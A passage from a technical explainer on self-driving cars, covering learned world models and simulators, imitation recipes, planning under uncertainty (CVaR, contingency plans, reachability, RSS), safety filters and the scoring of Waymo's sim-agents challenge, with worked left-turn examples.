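| Improved policy: equations for the car's own motion | 15.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Search, with the same equations | 25.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Search, with surroundings that ignore the car | 13.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

More than half of the 2019 method's crashes disappeared when the other cars could react. Those cars used policies closely related to the one being tested, so the share that would disappear if humans drove the other cars is unknown.

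The other rows show Sobal and colleagues' changes. The 2019 model has to learn from data how the car itself moves, although simple equations describe this well. The new position is the old one plus speed times direction times the time step, and braking and steering change the speed and direction. Sobal and colleagues use these equations for the car and keep the learned model for everything else. However, part of the improvement comes from a penalty they added for leaving the road. In a separate comparison, that penalty alone reduced the 2019 method's crash rate among reacting cars from 7.3% to 2.1%.

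The method in the last row goes further and assumes that the surroundings don't respond to the car. It predicts the traffic once, as if the car kept its speed and direction, and then adjusts the car's actions over the next three seconds to fit that prediction. This makes the search faster and its gradients simpler. The method had the fewest crashes in replayed traffic, where the assumption holds because recorded cars can't react. When the other cars could react, it had slightly more crashes than the improved policy.

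In one hand-made test, a car in front braked suddenly, and only this last method reacted in time. Its assumption that other drivers won't respond to the car was reasonable there, since a driver who brakes hard is not responding to the car behind. It would work poorly in a merge, because a driver who expects nobody to make room may never find a gap. The search is also slow, taking about half a second for each tenth of a second of driving, whereas a trained policy needs about a thousandth of a second.

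### A world on rails

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, make the same assumption but don't learn a model of the surroundings at all. They replay the recorded traffic and learn only how the car responds to steering, throttle and brakes. Since the surroundings are fixed, a computer can work out the value of every position the car might have been in, starting from the end of the recording and going backwards:

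Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [rₜ(s, a) + γVₜ₊₁(f(s, a))]

Here s is the car's state, meaning its position, direction and speed, and f is the model of the car's own motion. The reward rₜ comes from the recorded scene at time t, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a state is the highest sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state that any action can achieve. With 9,216 positions, four speeds, five directions and 28 possible actions, there are about 5 million combinations of state and action at each moment.

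A network that uses only cameras and the car's speed then learns to choose high-value actions. A recording of one path now also yields the right action for a car that is half a metre too far left or pointing at the kerb, which imitation does not provide. No expert has to demonstrate these actions, though a person has to write the reward. Chen and colleagues recorded with extra cameras turned 30 degrees to either side to get pictures that match these other positions.

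The method scored 31.37 on the public leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator. The previous leader, which had learned by trial and error from 40 times as much data, scored 24.98. But the new method completed only 58% of each route on average. Its recordings, about 69 hours of driving, came from the simulator's autopilot rather than from people.

Chen and colleagues admit that the assumption is false but argue that the easier training outweighs the error. In their tests, a version of Dreamer that learned a complete world model failed every route with a turn. It also failed them all when it received the replayed surroundings instead, so the difficulty of predicting other cars can't be the only cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that Dreamer's training data contained too few turns.

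At the left turn from the first section, replay can mislead the learner whether the recorded driver waited or pulled out. If he waited and the grey car drove through, replay never shows the learner that the grey car might have yielded. If he pulled out and the grey car braked for him, the replayed grey car brakes even if the learner stays behind the line. A policy trained on enough recordings of this second kind may learn to predict that oncoming cars will stop for no reason.

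### A learned simulator in a real product

Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system, used this general approach for a product on public roads (*Learning to Drive from a World Model*, 2025). They trained their policy in a simulator that responds to its steering, and built two versions of the simulator. One redraws recorded camera frames from the car's simulated position, and the other is a learned world model. Neither requires anyone to write driving rules.

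Goff and colleagues compared the policy trained in the world model with one trained only to imitate recordings. The imitation policy was more accurate in open loop, but in closed loop it passed only 5 of 24 tests in one set and 8 of 20 in another. The policy trained in the world model passed 24 of 24 and 19 of 20.

All the driving data in this comparison, including the data for the world model, came from people. So recordings can be enough to teach this kind of driving if the policy practises in a simulator built from them. Policies that copied the recordings directly mostly failed.

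About 500 users drove with the system for roughly two months. It is a Level 2 system, which a human driver must supervise at all times. The policy controlled only the steering, not when to brake or when to pull out in front of another car. A supervising driver also corrects steering errors before they become crashes, so this period of use provides little evidence of how safe the policy would be by itself.

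### An open recipe from 2026

Careful training can also make imitation much better than the early results suggest. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a driving policy that uses only a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the intended route. Unlike the policy in Kendall and colleagues' paper of the same title, it uses no trial and error. It has 68 million parameters and learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day on one computer with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI published the code, data and experiments in November 2026.

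The recipe withholds the inputs that make shortcuts easy until the network has learned to do without them:

1. The network learns to find roads and objects in camera images. It receives neither the car's speed nor the route.
2. The developers add a planner that receives the speed, and the policy learns to drive without a route.
3. They add target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route, while the part that interprets images stays fixed.

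The delay in the second input addresses the copycat problem. The third input creates another shortcut, because a network can learn to steer toward a target point even when the point is off the road. In the last stage, the developers therefore drop each of the three points with a probability of 91%. All three are missing from about 75% (0.91³) of the training examples, so the policy still has to use the camera.

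The network also receives the camera frame from one second earlier, which lets it estimate motion from the images. Its planner uses flow matching, so at a fork it can choose one road instead of averaging the two.

KE:SAI reports that the policy did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1 as having 10 billion parameters and trained it on 80,000 hours of driving, more than 40 times as much as the smaller policy used. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the smaller policy's training data included about seven hours of scenes prepared for AlpaSim. Across six benchmarks, KE:SAI found the policy about as good as the best published policies that also learn only by imitation, a group that excludes policies trained further in closed loop.

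Such further training is becoming common. NVIDIA now provides software for it, in which the policy first imitates recordings, then learns from its own driving in the simulator through reinforcement learning. NVIDIA gives the same reason for this training as Ross and Bagnell did in 2010, that small errors compound once a model's actions affect what it encounters next.

Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, some of them from KE:SAI, train driving agents without any recordings. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, they argue that planners trained by imitation struggle in new kinds of situations. Their own agents learn by *self-play*, driving among other learning agents on simulated maps, and come close to the best results on planning benchmarks they weren't specifically trained for. Self-play can produce as many near-misses as the training needs, but agents that have only driven among one another may expect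 other drivers to behave in ways that people don't.

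## How should a car act when several futures are possible?

A policy that has practised inside a model still has to commit to one action on the road while several futures remain possible. Suppose the car is waiting to turn left and the oncoming grey car has slowed down, so its driver is probably yielding. There is a 1% chance that he drives on instead. The car can go now, wait for the next gap, or creep forward for a moment and then decide. With invented costs that count both delay and damage, the options compare like this:

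| Action | Cost if he yields (99%) | Cost if he drives on (1%) | Expected cost | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Wait | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Creep, then decide | 5 | 22 | 5.17 | 8.4 |

Creeping has a cost of 5 when the driver yields, because the turn takes a little longer. It has a cost of 22 when he drives on, because the car still has to wait.

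### Averages, limits and bad cases

The *expected cost* is the sum of the possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. The expected cost of going is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A planner that minimises expected cost and can only go or wait therefore pulls out, and crashes in one out of 100 such turns.

The planner goes partly because the penalty for a crash is low. At 1,000, it is only 50 times the penalty for waiting, so the planner goes whenever the chance that the driver drives on is below 2%. If the designer raises the crash penalty to 100,000, the expected penalty for going rises to 1,000 and the planner waits. As with the pedestrian behind the van, the result depends on penalties that someone has to choose.

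A *chance constraint* avoids putting a price on the crash. The planner minimises the other costs, subject to

P(collision) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable risk. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, define the planning problem with a constraint of this kind. If ε is 2%, the car may go, and if ε is 0.5%, it may not. The constraint treats a scraped bumper and a death alike, unless the designer sets a separate limit for each. A limit per decision also adds up. A car that makes ten such turns a day, each at a permitted risk of 0.1%, would crash about once every 100 days.

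*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the worst 5% of turns, the driver drives on in one fifth of the cases and yields in the rest, so the average cost of going is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200. The cost of waiting is always 20. By this measure the car should wait, although going has the lower expected cost.

Planners usually compute CVaR from an equivalent formula:

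CVaR(C) = min over η of [η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / α]

C is the cost, and the best η is the cost at which the worst share of outcomes begins. If the car goes, η is 0 and the CVaR is 10 / 0.05 = 200. The formula is convenient because an optimiser can adjust η and the car's commands together. Zheng and colleagues list several driving planners that use CVaR for merging, cut-ins and motorway driving, and one that instead multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity.

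The designer still has to choose α. At 100%, CVaR is the expected cost, and at 1%, the CVaR of going is the cost of the crash. In this example, waiting has the lower CVaR for any α below 50%. CVaR also depends on the model's probabilities. If the model puts the chance that the driver drives on at 0.1% instead of 1%, the CVaR of going falls to 20, the same as waiting. If none of a forecaster's sample paths includes this future, going appears to have zero cost.

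### Deciding later

Creeping beats both alternatives by either measure, because the car doesn't have to decide until it knows more. Engineers call this a *contingency plan*. It has one beginning that suits every future and a separate continuation for each. In the version by Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, the planner minimises

Σₘ p(m) · Σₜ c(xₘ(t), uₘ(t))

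Here m is a possible future with probability p(m), and xₘ and uₘ are the car's states and commands if that future is the true one. Two conditions apply:

- Each continuation must avoid collisions in its own future, however improbable that future is.
- All the continuations must use the same commands up to the branching time, when the car can tell the futures apart.

Without the second condition, the planner would go in one future and wait in the other from the start, which is useless to a car that doesn't know which future it is in. The first condition rules out going now, whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 0.01%. Among the remaining plans, probabilities affect only how smoothly and quickly the car drives. *CogDrive* (2025) divides its plans in a similar way, with a first phase that must be safe under all predicted interactions.

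The car must reach the branching time while it can still stop. Suppose it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and its path enters the grey car's lane after 6 metres. It needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. After t seconds it has covered t² metres and is moving at 2t metres per second, so it can still stop short of the lane if

t² + 0.5 × 2t + (2t)² / (2 × 6) ≤ 6

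which holds until about 1.8 seconds. If the grey driver's choice is clear after one second, the car can set off at this rate and still stop. If the choice takes 2.5 seconds to become clear, the car has to start more gently.

Zheng and colleagues note that a branching time fixed in advance can make a car overly cautious or slow to respond. Most such plans also assume that all uncertainty disappears at one moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times, so a plan could split once when the grey car's intention becomes clear and again when a pedestrian's does.

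Phiquepal and Toussaint measured what contingency plans save. They simulated a car on a street where pedestrians at the side might cross. One comparison planner prepared to stop for every pedestrian whose intention was unclear. Another, possible only in simulation, knew in advance who would cross. Each result comes from 30 minutes of simulated driving, and the cost counts hard braking, hard acceleration and departures from the desired speed:

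| Pedestrians per km, share who cross | Worst-case plan | Contingency plan | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, of whom 5% | 7.8 m/s, cost 65.9 | 10.7 m/s, cost 30.8 | 12.6 m/s, cost 15.5 |
| 80, of whom 1% | 5.0 m/s, cost 93.5 | 8.6 m/s, cost 46.5 | 12.4 m/s, cost 18.7 |
| 80, of whom 25% | 2.9 m/s, cost 127.6 | 3.9 m/s, cost 115.7 | 4.2 m/s, cost 115.2 |

Like the worst-case planner, the contingency planner requires the car to be able to stop in the worst case. It drives faster because it doesn't brake early for people who will probably stay on the pavement. When a quarter of the pedestrians cross, the car has to stop so often that even perfect knowledge helps little.

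Only the nearest crossing pedestrian mattered to the car, so four pedestrians required five branches instead of 16. In a second test, the car had to swerve around obstacles that might be false radar detections. Every combination of real and false detections mattered, so the number of branches doubled with each uncertain obstacle.

A planner can reduce the tree by treating another driver's choice as certain once it is probable enough. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an illustrative threshold and warn that the result is only as reliable as the probability estimate. At the left turn, where the driver yields with 99% probability, this rule would remove the branch that contains the crash.

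### Planning for what the car will see

The costs of creeping in the first table assume that the car correctly predicts whether the driver will yield before it commits. If the car mistakes a driver who is about to drive on for one who is yielding one time in 20, the expected cost of creeping rises only to 5.7, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes more than doubles, to 18.2. If it does so one time in ten, that average is 28, and waiting is safer by this measure.

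To take this into account, a planner has to consider what it may observe later and how reliable the observation will be. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the lowest achievable cost V from a belief b is

V(b) = minₐ [C(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · V(b′)]

C(b, a) is the expected immediate cost of action a, o is what the car may observe next, and b′ is the updated belief. If creeping produces observations that distinguish drivers who yield from those who don't, the car's later decisions improve and V is lower.

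The difficulty is the amount of computation. With three actions and ten possible observations, each step multiplies the number of cases by 30, so eight steps give about 656 billion. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that solves every case exactly.

Practical methods find approximate solutions. Phiquepal and Toussaint describe some that compute a policy in advance for a selection of beliefs, and others that search only from the car's present belief, using a sample of the possible hidden states. Planning in longer pieces of motion makes the search much smaller, but the car doesn't react to what it sees during each piece, which is risky if a pedestrian appears partway through.

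Phiquepal and Toussaint's own planner for driving avoids the search by assuming that the uncertainty will be resolved after the shared beginning of the plan, whatever the car does. This makes planning fast enough for ten plans a second. But the planner assigns no value to moving forward to look behind a van, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. It also treats each pedestrian's intention as independent of the car, though a pedestrian may become more willing to cross after seeing the car slow down. Frequent replanning reduces the harm from these assumptions.

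### Every place the other car could be

Engineers who distrust the probabilities can plan for everything physically possible. The *reachable set* of the grey car at a given time contains every position the car could occupy at that time, under assumed limits on its acceleration and braking.

Suppose the grey car is 45 metres from the crossing point at 15 metres per second, accelerates at no more than 3 metres per second squared and brakes at no more than 8. Three seconds later, it may have stopped after 14 metres or travelled 58.5. It could reach the crossing point after 2.4 seconds. The turning car, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, needs 3.2 seconds to get 10 metres into the turn and out of the lane. The two sets overlap, so a worst-case planner waits. (These figures treat both cars as points, and their length would make the gap tighter still.)

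A related calculation works backwards from the crash to find all the states from which the car can't avoid a failure whatever it does. Zheng and colleagues call these states the *inevitable failure set*. After the turning car has accelerated for about 1.8 seconds, braking can no longer keep it out of the lane. If the grey car is then close enough and doesn't slow down, the two cars may be in this set, and a safety system that detects the danger only at that point is too late.

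*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, the most general method for computing such sets, divides the possible states into a grid and solves an equation over all of it. The grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. At 100 values per quantity, a grid for five quantities has 10 billion cells. Describing the positions, directions and speeds of two cars takes eight quantities, and that grid has a million times as many cells. Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit at about five quantities without strong simplifications. They also note that the method tends to produce very defensive driving.

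### The freezing robot

That defensiveness can bring a car to a halt. To be certain of clearing the lane, the turning car in the last example needs the grey car to be about 63 metres away when it sets off. If oncoming cars pass at 15 metres per second with 50 metres between them, the gaps are always too small for it to turn.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this difficulty for robots in crowds in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a dense enough crowd, a planner that must avoid every predicted person classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. After four seconds, a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle 12 metres wide, and a few such circles cover a street.

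Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate forecasts would not be enough, because uncertainty isn't the main cause of the problem. A robot facing people who walk towards it shoulder to shoulder would find no opening, even if it predicted each person's present course exactly. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a forecast that treats the robot as absent leaves this out. Trautman and Krause therefore modelled the robot and the pedestrians together, and tested the method on recordings of people entering and leaving a building.

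### Counting on other drivers to react

Driving planners have adopted the same idea. In one common form, the car is a "leader" that chooses its path assuming every other driver will respond in their own best interest. For example, the car can turn in front of an oncoming driver if it assumes that driver would rather brake than crash. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) builds both kinds of tree. In the first, the other driver keeps doing roughly what he is doing now, and in the second, a behavioural model predicts his reactions. It limits the size of the trees by branching only over the first few steps.

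The danger is that the other driver may not react. Suppose the grey car hasn't slowed down and is again 45 metres away at 15 metres per second. A driver who reacts within one second and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops after 43 metres, just short of the crossing point. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 51 metres and has to brake harder to avoid a crash, and one reading a text message may not brake at all.

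The planner also accepts smaller gaps when its model assigns a higher probability to other drivers braking, and smaller gaps give those drivers less time to react. If the model puts the chance of no reaction at 1% when it is really 5%, pulling out has an expected cost of 50, but the planner calculates 10. Accepting a gap because of such an error is a form of model exploitation.

A contingency plan can use other people's reactions without depending on them. The autonomous car moves forward enough to show that it is about to turn, but stays where it can still stop. If the grey car slows down, the autonomous car completes the turn. If the grey car doesn't slow down, the autonomous car has lost two seconds. Moving forward also helps with the frozen robot problem, since some drivers make room only for a car that has started to move. But the car needs enough space to do this safely, which it may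 not have at the end of a short merging lane.

### Fail-safe plans and safe distances

Another way to avoid freezing is to narrow the worst case. A *fail-safe trajectory* is a path that leads from the car's present situation to a safe stop, whatever other people do within certain limits. The car follows a simple rule:

1. Start from a position with a verified fail-safe trajectory.
2. Propose the next stretch of driving.
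3. Check that a new fail-safe trajectory exists from the end of that stretch.
4. If it does, drive the stretch and repeat. If not, follow the old fail-safe trajectory.

The car therefore always has a verified way out, and it needs to check only one path at a time instead of computing all the safe states. At the left turn, the fail-safe path initially ends in a stop before the 6th metre. Once the car is too close to stop there, the fail-safe path has to go all the way across to the far side. The car may get that close only after verifying that the grey car can't reach the lane first under the assumed limits.

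Zheng and colleagues point out that such guarantees assume other road users behave as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules. An emergency stop can cause a crash if the driver behind is following too closely.

*Responsibility-sensitive safety*, or RSS, makes the limits on other people's behaviour explicit. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the distance that a car should keep from the one in front. In the worst reasonable case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as a car can, at b_max. The rear car speeds up at rate a during its response time ρ, and only then brakes, at no less than b_min. The rear car must still stop in time, so the distance has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

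d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and if the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Suppose both cars are doing 15 metres per second, ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. The rear car travels 7.75 metres before it brakes and 32 metres while braking, and the front car travels 14 metres. The safe distance is then about 26 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared as well, it falls to about 10.

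These numbers therefore determine much of the trade-off between safety and progress. In city traffic, other drivers are likely to pull into a 26-metre gap, and the car then has to drop back. A 10-metre gap is too short if the road is wet. The formula also fails if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because that car then stops much faster than it could by braking.

RSS aims to ensure that a car doesn't *cause* a crash, but someone else can still run into a car that follows all the RSS rules. Another of these rules is that right of way is "given, not taken", so having priority doesn't excuse a driver who could have avoided a collision. The turning car can't rely on the grey driver to follow this rule if the grey driver isn't paying attention.

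### How fast past a parked van?

RSS also requires caution where the view is limited, and basic mechanics shows how much. Suppose the nearest place where a hidden pedestrian could step into the car's path is D metres ahead. A car at speed v travels vρ during its reaction time ρ and then v²/(2b) while braking at rate b. To stop in time, it needs

vρ + v²/(2b) ≤ D

Solving this for v gives the highest safe speed:

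v = −bρ + √(b²ρ² + 2bD)

With 15 metres of view, half a second of reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, v = −3 + √189, or about 10.7 metres per second (39 km/h). The limit changes considerably with the assumptions:

| View | Reaction time | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10.7 m/s |
| 15 m | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8.7 m/s |
| 15 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² (snow) | 6.8 m/s |
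| 5 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 5.3 m/s |

A small excess of speed raises the impact speed more than one might expect. At 12 metres per second, only 1.3 above the limit, the car is still moving at 6 metres per second when it reaches the pedestrian. A braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows, and this car reaches the pedestrian before the last few metres of its stopping distance.

The formula assumes that whoever appears stands still. If a cyclist comes out from behind the van and rides towards the car at 5 metres per second, the cyclist covers part of the 15 metres before the car stops, and the highest safe speed falls to 6.6 metres per second. The formula also assumes that the sensors recognise a person as soon as any part of them is visible, and that the brakes reach full strength immediately.

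In another respect, the formula is too strict. As the car approaches the van, D and the permitted speed both shrink towards zero, so the car would have to stop beside every parked van. Human drivers don't, partly because they leave some space to the side. If the edge of the van is 1.5 metres from the car's path, a pedestrian walking out at 1.5 metres per second gives the car one second's notice. That may be enough time for the car to stop or to pass. A child who runs out gives it half a second or less.

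Probability doesn't appear in the formula either, so the limit is the same however likely it is that someone is there. Zheng and colleagues describe a newer approach, by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, that combines reachable sets with contingency plans. It computes where hidden road users could get to and requires the car to have a braking plan in case they appear, but the main plan doesn't have to assume they are there. However, Zheng and colleagues say that most contingency planners still don't assess hidden areas explicitly.

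### Checking a learned policy before it acts

A learned policy comes with no guarantee like those above, so engineers often put a *safety filter* between it and the controls. One kind switches to a backup, such as emergency braking, when the car gets close to the edge of the states that the filter counts as safe. Another changes the policy's command as little as possible. It uses a function B of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe, called a *control barrier function*, and chooses the command u closest to the policy's proposal such that

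B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(present state)

B can then shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step, so it never becomes negative.

In this example, B is the distance to the oncoming lane minus the car's braking distance. The car is 5 metres from the lane, travelling at 4 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so B is 5 − 1.33 = 3.67 metres. The policy outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, which would reduce B to 3.12 metres after a tenth of a second. With γ = 0.1, the filter requires B to be at least 3.30 metres at that point. It therefore sends the car the closest command that meets this requirement, which is to brake at about 0.5 metres per second squared. If the grey car has clearly stopped, the filter can drop the constraint and let the car proceed.

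The filter's model can also be wrong. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, its braking distance is 4 metres and the true margin is 1 metre, not 3.67. Zheng and colleagues stress that neither the policy nor the filter protects against a hazard missing from both. They also report that, during training, a filter can hide the policy's mistakes so well that the policy never learns to avoid them.

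One response is to adjust the filter using an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. ATOM-CBF, a 2026 method described by Zheng and colleagues, widens the safety margin as the car's measurements become less like those in its training data. The car then slows gradually instead of switching abruptly to an emergency mode. This works only if the uncertainty estimate rises in unfamiliar scenes, and the estimates from several of the methods covered earlier stay low there.

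Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such a check in a commercial driverless service. The company says it has added an independent onboard validation layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo presents the layer as its answer to the difficulty of understanding how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions.

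Waymo calls the layer AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check can judge situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is harder to verify than a braking formula. Waymo's description includes no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous plans it misses.

A second system that checks the driving system's planned paths adds less safety if both fail in the same situations. Suppose the driving system proposes a dangerous path once in a million decisions and the check misses one dangerous path in 100. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million decisions. But if both systems rely on the same perception and it misses a pedestrian, the check will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

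### Computing only what could change the plan

All these methods share the same tenth of a second, so it makes sense to spend computing time on the uncertainty that affects the decision. In the left-turn example, if the car can only go or wait, the better option has an expected cost of 10. If the car knew in advance what the other driver would do, it would go 99% of the time and wait 1% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.2. Knowing the driver's intention is therefore worth 9.8, and creeping gains about half of that. Knowing what a driver two streets away will do is worth nothing, however uncertain that driver's behavior is, because it would not change the car's decision.

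Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, apply this idea to a car that can send a difficult scene to a large vision-language model in a data centre. The large model recognises more objects than the car's own software, but its answers take time and cost money. Their system, SIGMA, generates several versions of the scene that fit what the sensors detected, with the obstacles in slightly different places. It plans a path through each and computes the average saving,

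E[(J_cautious − J_resolved) / J_cautious]

J_cautious is the cost of the car's plan when it leaves extra room around every uncertain obstacle, and J_resolved is the cost when the obstacles' positions are known. SIGMA queries the large model only if J_cautious exceeds J_resolved by more than the cost of the query and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The car's own controller operates the steering and brakes throughout.

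Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in the CARLA simulator. On a 110-metre route with four objects unfamiliar to the car's software, SIGMA queried the large model twice, while a system that queried it every five seconds did so four times. SIGMA finished in 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 24.1 for the fixed schedule and 25.9 for a car without the large model. At a crossroads with a slow vehicle ahead, SIGMA took 17.3 seconds against 23.4, because it queried the model when overtaking was possible.

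SIGMA's advantage depended on the difficulty of the scene. In 30 random runs for each setting, it was slightly slower than the fixed schedule with zero or one unknown objects, and faster with two. Its success rate, which counted collisions and getting stuck as failures, was more than 6% higher than the next best system's. The reported halving of requests comes from the single 110-metre route, and all the results are from simulation. Chen and colleagues leave uncertainty about other drivers' intentions, the main difficulty at the left turn, to future work.

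SIGMA's measure also undervalues some kinds of information. It varies the positions of objects the car has detected, so it can't account for the chance that a second look might reveal a pedestrian the car missed. And because it compares everything with a cautious plan, it mostly assigns value to finding that the road is clearer than the car assumed.

Related methods decide how much to use a world model. Zidan and colleagues describe FutureX, which uses its world model only when a scene is complex enough to need it. Ma and colleagues mention RISE, which estimates how much a longer rollout would improve the plan before computing it, and AdaReP, which replans more often when predictions turn out wrong or small changes have large effects. Phiquepal and Toussaint's results suggest that planning for a few futures can provide most of the benefit. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre and 1% of them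 crossing, a worst-case plan had an objective value of 93.5, where lower is better. Two branches reduced this to 53.2, and five reduced it to 46.5 but took twice as long to plan.

A planner that skips unimportant futures needs a way to detect when it has skipped one that matters. For example, a quick first estimate may rate the area behind the van as irrelevant because nobody is visible there. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest reserving some computing time for futures that the first estimate rated unimportant. They also suggest that the car settle any critical doubt before it takes an action it can't reverse, by looking again, waiting or using a backup plan.

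## Can simulated crashes stand in for real ones?

Developers can use a simulator to measure how often a safety check lets a dangerous plan through, which they can't do on public roads because some of those plans would hurt people. But a simulated crash is informative only if the simulated drivers react to the car roughly as real drivers would.

### Traffic that ignores the car

The simplest simulator replays recorded traffic, so a car behind may drive into the tested car when a real driver would have braked. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that replay makes other drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because they cannot leave their recorded path. Sobal and colleagues' highway tests showed that this can greatly inflate the number of crashes.

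Developers can instead control the other cars with simple rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common choice, sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front. These simulated drivers are never distracted, and Montali and colleagues consider them too accommodating. A policy tested only among them could push into any gap without crashing. Yet *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* finds that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically use either simple rules or replay.

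Sim agents, the learned models of road users that react to the tested car, are meant to behave more like people. Most are trained on recordings, with the same methods as the path forecasters described earlier.

### How Waymo scores a simulator

For each scene, Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, gives entrants a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic. An entrant's model then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second, for up to 128 road users. At each step, the model must account for what every road user has done so far. A model that predicts all eight seconds at once doesn't qualify, because its simulated road users couldn't respond to unexpected events.

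The rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents* also require the model of the self-driving car to be separate from the model of everyone else. Engineers could then, in principle, put a new version of the driving software into the same simulated traffic.

As with path forecasts, each scene has only one recorded future to compare the simulations with. A low collision rate proves little, as Montali and colleagues note, because agents that never move don't collide. The distance from the recorded path penalises reasonable alternatives. The challenge therefore measures how probable the recorded behaviour is according to the 32 simulations:

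1. For each road user, the scoring program computes features such as speed, at every step of every simulation.
2. It sorts the values of each feature into bins, which gives a histogram.
3. It looks up the share of simulated values in the bin that contains each recorded value.
4. It combines these shares into one number per feature, then takes a weighted average over the features.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the result as

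score = Σ_d w_d · (Π P_d)^(1/n)

Here w_d is the weight of feature d, each P_d is one of the shares from step 3, and n is the number of shares. The nth root of the product is a geometric mean, so a few very improbable values can lower the score a lot.

Suppose the recorded grey car spends half its time near 15 metres per second and half near 5. If the simulated versions spend 40% of their time in the bin near 15 and 10% in the bin near 5, the score for speed is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. Even 32 exact copies of the recording would score √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the best possible score can be well below 1.

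These are the weights for 2025, with the scores of SMART-R1, the top entry when its developers submitted it that year:

| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Turning rate | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Change in turning rate | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Time to collision at present speeds | 0.10 | 0.83 |
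| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The weighted total is 0.786. Collisions and leaving the road make up half the weight, and the leading models score almost the maximum on both.

### What reinforcement fine-tuning added

*Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) introduces SMART-R1, which builds on the token-based motion model SMART. SMART suffers from covariate shift when it runs by itself. An existing remedy lets the model drive during training. At each step, it takes whichever of its most probable movements stays closest to the recording, so it learns to recover from situations it produced.

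Pei and colleagues add a stage of reinforcement learning that uses the challenge's own score as the reward. They subtract 0.77, about what the model already achieved, from the score of a simulation, and make the movements in that simulation more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and another round of imitation follows.

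The highest comparable score among the published results here belongs to *AutoWorld* (2026), a simulator that learned by imitation alone:

| Simulator | Score |
|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7814 |
| SMART, trained further on its own simulated situations | 0.7846 |
| SMART-R1, with reinforcement learning as well | 0.7858 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.0012, less than half of what the earlier remedy added. Most of the gain came from leaving the road less often. In a smaller comparison, three standard reinforcement-learning methods made the score worse, as did repeating the imitation stage.

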